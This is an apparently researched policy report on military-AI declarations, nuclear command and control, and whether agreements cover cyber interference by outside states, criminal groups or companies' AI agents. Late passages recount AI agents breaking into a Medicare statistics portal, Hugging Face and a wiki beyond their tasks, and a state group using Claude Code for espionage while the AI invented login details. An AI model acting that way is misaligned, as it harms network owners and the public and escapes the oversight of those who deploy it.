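# International agreements on military AI and nuclear command, and whether they cover cyberattacks by third parties

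## Nuclear command systems, military AI and what counts as a third party

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade and military artificial intelligence in general since 2023. A few of the resulting texts deal with nuclear weapons. Older agreements cover related subjects, including nuclear accidents, nuclear terrorism, cybercrime and the conduct of states in cyberspace. Few of these documents deal in much detail with interference from outside the agreement, whether by a state that never joined it, a criminal or terrorist group, or a private company's AI agent (software that works through a task on its own).

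International agreements offer little protection against cyberattacks by third parties. In most agreements on military AI, states commit to handling their own systems responsibly. The rules that do apply to third parties come from treaties and norms that states wrote for other purposes, and these seldom mention AI or nuclear command. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) surveyed the 2025 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* and judged many of them still exploratory. States were agreeing on terms and listing concerns but had not yet reached concrete remedies.

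### From sensor to decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to receive warning of a nuclear attack, decide what to do and send orders. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Throughout NC3, the need to ensure that a launch order from the president always gets through conflicts with the need to ensure that no weapon ever detonates without one.

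The American system is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in space and in the air, and a budget forecast of $154 billion to maintain and modernise them between 2025 and 2034. Most public detail concerns the United States, and other nuclear powers' systems differ. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe Russia's network as comparable in age and scale and China's as simpler, with less Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises concern that one failure could disable the whole system.

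When a ballistic missile is launched, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its engine within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it in flight. The satellites and radars send their readings to command centres, where software checks them for signs of a launch. If the readings pass preset thresholds, the software raises an alert automatically.

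As a safeguard, American practice at this point requires two independent sensor systems that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, to report the threat. The official name for this is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service. A confirmed alert goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other available information. Meanwhile, decision-support systems (software that sorts information or suggests options while a person decides) calculate where each missile is heading and how long remains, compare the tracks with intelligence databases and lay out possible responses. Once the president has decided, another program helps compose the authenticated order, which travels by cable, satellite, radio or relay aircraft to the missile silos, bombers and submarines. An intercontinental missile can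 arrive in under thirty minutes, so all of this has to happen within that time.

The early-warning system, the front half of that chain, consists of the satellites, radars and data links that detect and report an attack. It is awkward to protect by law because, as Saltini and colleagues note, most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, a condition specialists call entanglement. States could therefore argue over whether a promise to leave "nuclear command" alone covers a radar that also guides ordinary missile defences. The communications also run partly over commercial infrastructure, as Cortino and Murphy point out, and some of the links are simple phone lines. An outsider could plausibly disrupt part of the chain without intending to touch anything nuclear.

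### Where AI enters the chain

In today's semi-automated warning systems, software detects and tracks objects, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) collects the main proposals for automating these systems further. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other proposed tools would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect abnormal readings from a failing sensor. Detecting sensor failures is appealing because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

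In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) published a more ambitious plan in a call for bids titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It asked companies for AI that would merge satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the operator's display within five seconds, preferably two. The unit wants both readable displays for people and direct machine-to-machine links "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The call does not name NC3, but missile warning is part of NC3's work, and the unit has at least not ruled out automated workflows.

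The evidence is weaker further along the chain. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, with a secondary role in targeting, where it would keep re-ranking strike options as new intelligence came in. They say that much of the field is classified and that they had to draw inferences from incomplete information. One of their sources is a 2025 statement by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. He called AI "central" to the modernisation of NC3 and said that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

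The editorial in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, give a calmer account of the Pentagon. In their view, nuclear AI there is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though they report progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Their account is more specific and probably the better guide to American priorities. But if most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, AI bought for ordinary intelligence work can affect a nuclear warning without anyone having approved a "nuclear AI" project.

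*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about a case from the spring of 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence was false, and the US military had already made quick preparations to intercept the ship by force. No outsider had tampered with anything, and people were in charge at every stage, but they were acting on bad information. Interference with a warning system would put them in the same position.

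### Treaties, resolutions, political commitments

Whether an agreement helps in such a case depends partly on what kind it is. A treaty legally binds only the states that join it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. It can still affect private people indirectly, by requiring those states to make an act a crime and to prosecute or extradite anyone who commits it. Treaties can also expire, as New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, did in February 2026. Nothing followed it, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

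UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. A large majority still shows what most states think, and states sometimes treat a resolution as evidence of existing law. The Assembly can also act without unanimity. It adopted its third resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2025, while the expert group in Geneva that handles the same subject can act only by consensus.

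A political commitment is a promise that creates no legal obligation. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that breaks such a promise damages its reputation and loses the other side's trust, but it cannot be taken to court over the breach. Political commitments can still be useful, and one can be more precise than a treaty. Confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines and notifications that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons, can be set out in either a treaty or a political commitment.

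Most of these rules also assume attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state is legally responsible for it. Investigators may identify the attackers but be unable to show that a government directed them, and the legal test for that link is a separate topic in the law on cyber operations. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of NC3 in a way that looks like an attack on a state's nuclear capability, and that the wrong country might be blamed. Officers watching a missile warning have only minutes, which is too short for careful attribution that can take weeks or months.

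### Third parties and three test incidents

A third party is anyone who is neither a party to an agreement nor acting for a party. The status depends on the agreement, so Russia is a third party to an understanding between the United States and China but a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A third party can be an outside state, a non-state actor, or a private company together with its AI agents. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act under the authority of any state, such as a ransomware gang or a terrorist organisation. A company also fits that definition, but it is a separate category here because it has a registered address and a government that can regulate it, and because it may cause damage without anyone in it intending to. International law places no duties on software, so the legal questions about an agent's actions concern the company and the states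 connected to it.

A proxy is a group that acts for a state without being one of its organs. If that state is a party to the agreement, its proxy is not a third party, and the state may be in breach. An accuser has to prove that the group acts for the state, and states use proxies largely because this is hard to prove. A contractor who runs software for a defence ministry may likewise be acting for the state.

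Three hypothetical incidents help compare the agreements. In each, the target is the data chain that carries satellite and radar readings to the command centre of a nuclear-armed state. The incidents happen in peacetime, with nobody hurt and no missile in the air, but for several hours the officers on duty cannot tell whether the information on their screens is accurate.

In incident A, an outside state interferes with the data chain and poses as the victim's nuclear rival. The first evidence points to the rival, which has done nothing and may not know that anything has happened.

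In incident B, the culprit is a criminal or terrorist group that answers to no government. Criminals might want a ransom, and terrorists might hope to provoke a war they could not fight themselves. Either way, the members live on the territory of a state that did not send them.

In incident C, a private company gives an AI agent an ordinary task, and while carrying it out the agent gets into the data chain without being told to. The company notices only afterwards. According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their systems broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, but an agent getting from a corporate network into a warning system is still hypothetical.

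Four questions then bring out the differences between one agreement and another:

1. Whom does it bind? The answer may be the states that ratified a treaty, two governments that made each other a promise, or nobody in the legal sense.
2. Does it cover the target? An agreement about autonomous weapons may have no bearing on a data link, and a pledge about the decision to launch may leave out the sensors that inform the decision.
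3. Does it cover the actor? A text that speaks only of states can still reach a criminal group through the duty to prosecute. It is less likely to reach a company whose agent acted without anyone's intent, since criminal law usually looks for intent.
4. What must anyone do? The duty may be to prevent the interference, to notify those at risk, to punish whoever did it, or to hold back, either from interfering or from striking in response.

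The importance of these duties varies by incident. Punishment is the natural response to B, but it is nearly useless in the first hours of any of the three incidents. In C, the company may be the only party that knows the disturbance was an accident, so a duty to notify, and a number to call, would do more good than any penalty. In A, the innocent rival has the most to gain from a channel for denying involvement, provided the victim believes the denial.

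### Why civilian AI law does not fill the space

Binding AI law exists on the civilian side, but its two best-known texts exclude defence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention's scope, and Article 3(2) does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act of 2024 excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October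 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have signed, while Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are not on the list. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the only party so far relies on a law with a similar exclusion. A commercial agent like the one in incident C would not fall outside the AI Act merely because it strayed into a military network. Its maker could still have to answer to European regulators, but the Act does not require those regulators to warn a foreign command centre that its screens are wrong.

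## How an outsider's intrusion could reach a nuclear decision

Unless an intruder can forge an authenticated launch order, an intrusion can lead to a nuclear strike only if someone with authority believes something false and acts on it. An outsider could cause this by corrupting warning data, cutting communications, tampering with the software officers use for advice, or leaving evidence that implicates the wrong state. Separate sensors, human checks and isolated networks make this harder, but they protect much better against false missile warnings than against misplaced blame.

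### False warning data

To cause a launch, false data would have to resemble a real attack, appear in reports from two different kinds of sensor, and withstand questioning by officers at several command centres, all before the supposed missiles were due to land. Faults tested part of this process in 1979 and 1980, when they made American officers' screens show large Soviet attacks that were not happening. No intruder was involved, but the officers on duty could not be sure of the cause at first, so the alarms are good evidence of how the safeguards work when the data are wrong.

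On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning. It also appeared on screens in the Pentagon's command centre and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician mistakenly loading a training tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified files, test software got onto the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

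Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Radars also showed no attack.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a fault further down the chain. To check that the lines were working, NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. A failing chip worth less than half a dollar turned some of the zeros into twos. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller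 ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs another half hour of activity. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles, 200 of them. Officers there convened a conference call and upgraded it to a more serious kind at 2:49, although by then every command post had reportedly concluded that the data were false. The upgrade triggered further precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert ended at 2:58. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again.

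The military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke him by telephone at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems likelier, because the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

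In both years the separate sensors correctly showed no attack, but the human checks worked less well. In June 1980, officers had these readings directly from satellites and radars and still gave a good deal of weight to a screen of random numbers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* attributes this largely to checklists, which did not cover what to do about a machine that nobody trusted.

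Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable step. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms, was less confident and argued that they could have escalated further if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was still under way. The nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair worried that this weakened the old safeguard of confirming the attack first.

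An attacker could choose to interfere during a crisis, whereas a chip would fail during one only by chance. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who reported on the alarms to the Senate, already feared that an adversary could put "stray and erroneous data" into the system and confuse its operators until the whole system lost its value.

### Lost communications

An outsider who could not fake an attack might still be able to cut the links between sensors, command centres and leaders. This would lead to a launch only if many channels failed together and someone mistook the silence for the start of an attack. The American two-sensor rule helps because a loss of contact does not count as a sensor report of an attack. Launch orders can also travel by several independent means, so the loss of one cable or satellite should not cut off the forces.

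The greater danger is probably losing contact with satellites and radars during a false alarm. PBS describes reassurance as the more important strategic role of early-warning satellites, since they have let leaders see that no attack was coming. Had the satellite and radar links been down on 9 November 1979, officers would have had no way to check whether the missiles on their screens were real.

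Some command systems are designed to respond partly to a loss of contact. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Its conditions included nuclear explosions and loss of contact with political and military leaders. If the conditions were met, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. By this account, an outsider could not have triggered Perimeter just by cutting communications, because the system also required nuclear explosions and action by the crew. The National Security Archive says the system may have been in operation as late as the early 1990s and that only Russian records can show how it evolved.

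In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, similarly lists launch authority delegated in advance, for instance to submarine commanders, among the conditions that could make compromised communications catastrophic in a crisis. A commander who already has permission to fire does not need a message from the capital, and the capital cannot order him to stop if communications are down.

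### Tampered decision support

An outsider could intrude less conspicuously through decision-support systems. The intruder would have to alter the software or its input data so that it produced a wrong but believable assessment, and officers would have to accept that assessment without checking the original readings. Running the system on an isolated network makes it hard for an outsider to reach, and officers who keep a separate view of the sensor data may notice the mistake.

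The June 1980 alarms suggest that this chance is smaller than it sounds. Officers then saw a plain count of missiles and could call NORAD to ask whether any sensor had detected them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* considers the same situation, but with officers seeing an AI-generated assessment instead of a count. A call to NORAD might then settle nothing, because perhaps nobody there would know how the software had reached its answer. Johnson also raises automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which can lead operators to miss a real attack as well as believe in a false one.

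It is hard to say how exposed American nuclear forces are to this. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was talking about the analysis of large data streams, which could mean routine intelligence work rather than missile warning. The statement therefore may not contradict Scharre and Depp's finding that nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon.

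Kimball worries that faster processing will weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the main decisions. This matters for any promise to keep a human in charge, because a president could make the final decision personally but base it on a summary that an outsider has corrupted.

### Blame on the wrong state

An intruder might prompt a nuclear decision without faking a missile attack, by breaking into a network that a nuclear-armed state cares about. That state would have to notice the intrusion, mistake the intruder for its rival, see the break-in as preparation for a nuclear strike, and respond before investigators could correct the error.

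Separate sensors still help, since they would show that no missiles are in the air and there is nothing to retaliate against. They cannot show who broke in or whether an attack is coming tomorrow. Isolating networks helps less here than in other cases, because an intrusion into an ordinary system that also serves nuclear forces could cause the same alarm as one into a dedicated nuclear system. The main safeguards are time, careful attribution and a way for the accused government to deny involvement credibly.

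Attributing cyberattacks is getting harder. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators long treated sophistication as a sign of a state's involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, now considers that sign unreliable. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The report cannot show how common such campaigns are, because the company selected its most notable cases and mainly sees misuse of its own models, but even a few are enough to make it unsafe to infer a state's involvement from an attacker's skill.

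Automated defences could make a mistaken attribution worse. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports a warning from Jiang, an expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. If a third party caused the original activity, it would not have to imitate the rival, because the victim's automated response would provoke the rival.

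### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances but is itself unchanged, much as the third party would stay out of the war it started. According to Johnson, Cold War strategists worried mainly about a small or new nuclear power that would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other.

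Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that a terrorist group may not need its own nuclear weapon to start a nuclear war between two powers. It could try to make them use their weapons by corrupting the information they rely on, which he argues is becoming easier than acquiring a bomb or building a crude radioactive device. He acknowledges that many people considered the idea of a group starting such a war unworkable, partly because terrorists were unlikely ever to obtain a nuclear weapon.

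His argument rests on several changes that reinforce one another. Modern command systems collect more data than people can check, more of the processing is automatic, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. Leaders under stress also tend to see what they expect. In one of his scenarios, a non-state group attacks two rival states at once and leads each to believe the other is responsible, which he calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". In another, fake satellite images show one side moving its mobile missile launchers, and the other side strikes first.

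Johnson also gives a real, though mild, example. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that his country was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the report as fictitious. The invented story led a nuclear-armed government to respond in public, but only with a tweet, which is far short of launching a weapon.

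There are good reasons to doubt that an outsider could go much further. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and Johnson's scenarios are fictional. They depend on leaders ordering a first strike because of a hack, a video or a set of images before they learn the truth from their own sensors or the other side. Johnson acknowledges that technical checks might expose a forgery, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomatic channels. He also thinks less sophisticated non-state groups probably couldn't attack early-warning satellites and radars. He expects AI to make such attacks easier, and Anthropic's cases support him on ordinary networks but are much weaker evidence about isolated military ones.

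It is also doubtful that a state would want to try this. It would have to stay hidden from two nuclear powers with every reason to find it, and it would have to live with the consequences of their war. Those risks should deter most governments, but they might not deter a group that wants a catastrophe.

A catalytic war that begins in calm times therefore looks very unlikely. Interference during an existing crisis is a more serious possibility, because the outsider would only have to strengthen suspicions that leaders already held. A catalytic war also requires a deliberate act, so the definition would exclude a company's AI agent that strayed into a warning system, as in incident C. The officers monitoring the system, however, could not tell whether the intrusion was deliberate.

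### What intruders have reached so far

None of the public cases considered here, from 2020 to 2026, shows an outsider altering a nuclear warning or launch system. This is only modestly reassuring, because a government would have strong reasons to keep such an incident secret. Before June 1980, nobody even logged the accidental faults that caused NORAD's computers or communications equipment to send out false information two or three times a year.

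The intruders who came closest to nuclear weapons got into the office networks of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that makes and maintains the weapons. The NNSA does not run missile warning or transmit launch orders. Fortune (2020) reported in December that suspected Russian hackers had targeted the agency as part of a wider operation and affected only unclassified systems.

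A second intrusion began on 18 July 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document software. The Energy Department's press secretary confirmed the intrusion and said it had affected a small number of systems, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed source who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information.

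States were probably behind at least part of this campaign, which hit hundreds of organisations. Microsoft (2025) identified two Chinese state groups exploiting the flaw and a third group, based in China, that used it to spread ransomware. But that finding concerns the campaign as a whole, and it is less clear who entered the NNSA's systems. One victim was the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* cites a source in the investigation who suspected a Russian group. The security firm Resecurity instead suggested that Chinese groups had developed the attack and Russian criminals had reused it once it was public.

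So the same break-in could have been the work of China, Russia or criminals who wanted money. Investigators could not agree in public whether it looked more like test incident A or B. The intruders reached the plant's office systems but not its production machinery, which specialists think is probably on a separate network. That separation apparently helped keep the damage small.

The clearest case of a state using AI agents came a few months later. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, which it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.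 The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six key points in each operation. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic mentions no nuclear command system among the targets. The case shows that AI can do much of the work of espionage against ordinary networks when a state chooses the targets.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, not a state, breached an Australian government website. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and was running without the usual safeguards of the public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance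 scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records or deleted anything, but it did create a small test file on the server, which shows that it could write files as well as read them.

This is the nearest real parallel to incident C, and the delay afterwards is as relevant as the breach. OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and they used an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*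 (2026). The delay was embarrassing in the case of a statistics website, but even 36 hours would be far too long during a false missile alarm.

Other incidents of this kind occurred that year. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, during what the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes as a test of their maximum cyber capability. Earlier in the year, a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters published a story about it.

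## The declarations on responsible military AI

Since 2023, governments have endorsed four non-binding texts on the responsible use of military AI. The United States led the negotiation of one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The other three came out of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The four texts deal almost entirely with how armed forces should build, test and use their own AI. Only the second and third summit texts mention hostile outsiders, mostly as a danger that each state should guard against at home.

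### How the nuclear clause disappeared

The US State Department unveiled the first version of the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, during the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its twelve statements. One is that states should keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

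The word "informing" extended this clause beyond the launch order that executes a nuclear decision to the early-warning satellites, radars and analysis software that inform it. The clause did not address interference by third parties, and a state could comply with it fully while acting on false data.

No other state publicly endorsed this version. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, still recorded no endorsers in October. The United States then negotiated a revised text with other governments, and this text omitted the nuclear clause. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates the revision to 9 November. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many signatories did not want to agree to limits on nuclear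 weapons because they thought this would treat the weapons as legitimate. He expected the omission to have little effect on American policy, which already required human control, but he still wanted Washington to find another forum for the clause.

Depp considers the remaining changes either improvements or very minor. The clear improvements include a requirement on transparency and a new phrase on training. The February text required only that defence staff be able to audit how a system was developed, while the November text also requires the methods and data to be transparent to them. The phrase on training addresses automation bias.

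But some changes went in the other direction. Under the February text, states were to design military AI that could detect unintended consequences and be shut down if it misbehaved. In the November text, these abilities became examples of safeguards that a state might choose. The negotiators also removed a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI. The export line was the only one that dealt with what happens to a system after it leaves the endorsing state's control.

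### Security and system failure

The November text, which Japan's foreign ministry hosts as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures lettered A to J. The best guide to their meaning is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a commentary by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and the law professor Chris Jenks. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" covers much more than weapons, including decision-support systems, software that merges surveillance data, and even payroll programs.

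The declaration would therefore cover a machine-learning filter that removes false missile tracks, but not a cable carrying raw radar readings, because the cable contains no AI. The target in the three test incidents is a data chain containing both kinds of equipment, so the declaration would cover only some parts of it.

Measure I is the most relevant to an intrusion. Under it, states should rigorously test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI throughout a system's life. They should also monitor systems that keep learning after deployment to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be more rigorous when failure could have worse consequences, but they do not discuss attackers. Still, missile warning software is among the most consequential military software, and a state that took the measure seriously would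 have good reason to test it against deliberately falsified data as well as ordinary faults.

Under Measure J, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Steene and Jenks give the example of automated equipment that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if the flight goes wrong, faster than a person could. The measure does not distinguish between a fault and sabotage, so it would also apply to a hacked system.

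This is less helpful for missile warning than for a rocket. Officers would first have to notice that a decision-support system was corrupted. They could then switch it off safely only if they had a separate view of the satellite and radar readings. Otherwise, they would lose access to those readings during an alarm.

Measure G calls for training so that users understand a system's limits and do not simply accept its output. This would help in any of the test incidents, regardless of who was responsible. Measure F covers audits, but Steene and Jenks stress that it gives no access to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment, so a government wrongly accused of an attack could not use it to ask for the victim's records.

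The ten measures do not require states to leave other states' systems alone, to stop criminals who attack those systems, or to warn a foreign government of an accident.

### Endorsers of a stalled declaration

The revised declaration attracted support quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and the number had reached 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). It stood at 54 in March 2024, when the State Department held the first meeting of the endorsers. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The best figure available is close to 60 nations by October, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks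 announced in remarks reported by DefenseScoop (2024).

According to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Britain and France had endorsed the declaration by November 2023, but China had not. Depp adds that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed by March 2024. The nuclear-armed endorsers were therefore the United States, Britain and France. They are NATO allies, so each is unlikely to mistake a third party's cyberattack for preparation for an attack by one of the other two.

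The work then stopped, which Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* attributes to the change of American administration in 2025. The declaration has no expiry date, so the endorsers remain formally committed to it, including its promise to continue their discussions, but the government that ran the process has lost interest.

The United States still seems to want some of the declaration's safeguards, but no longer as part of an agreement with other countries. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" and limits AI only to "any lawful use", according to Just Security. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders faster adoption but also calls for systems that are reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington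 Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Steene and Jenks had used that directive as their example of oversight by senior officials.

### The Hague and Seoul

About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The American Society of International Law counted 57 governments that agreed to the summit's Call to Action. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. India and Israel were not among them.

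The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 points, and none mentions nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. The point most relevant to the security of a warning system is a general one about protecting data and ensuring its quality. Companies and other private organisations are mentioned often, but as partners in a discussion and never as possible attackers. A Reuters report, published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, called the text "modest". The Call to Action is the only REAIM text that both the United States and China have endorsed, and its lack of specific demands probably made that easier.

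The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), and more than 60 endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action. The fifth of its twenty paragraphs covers both nuclear decisions and weapons of mass destruction.

The REAIM (2024) Blueprint's sentence on nuclear decisions repeats the wording that negotiators had removed from the Political Declaration, including "informing and executing". It ends with a new phrase, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This partly answers the objection that Depp describes, since a state could now support human control without appearing to accept nuclear weapons as permanent. News reports simplified the sentence. AFP's headline was about who should control the weapons, and its quotation left out the part about informing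 decisions, which covers sensors and analysis software.

The sentence on weapons of mass destruction is about preventing AI from contributing to their proliferation "by state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". The concern is that terrorists might use AI to acquire such a weapon. But Johnson's argument about catalytic war was that terrorists might not need a bomb of their own. Incident B falls outside the sentence because a group that corrupts another country's warning data does not acquire a weapon.

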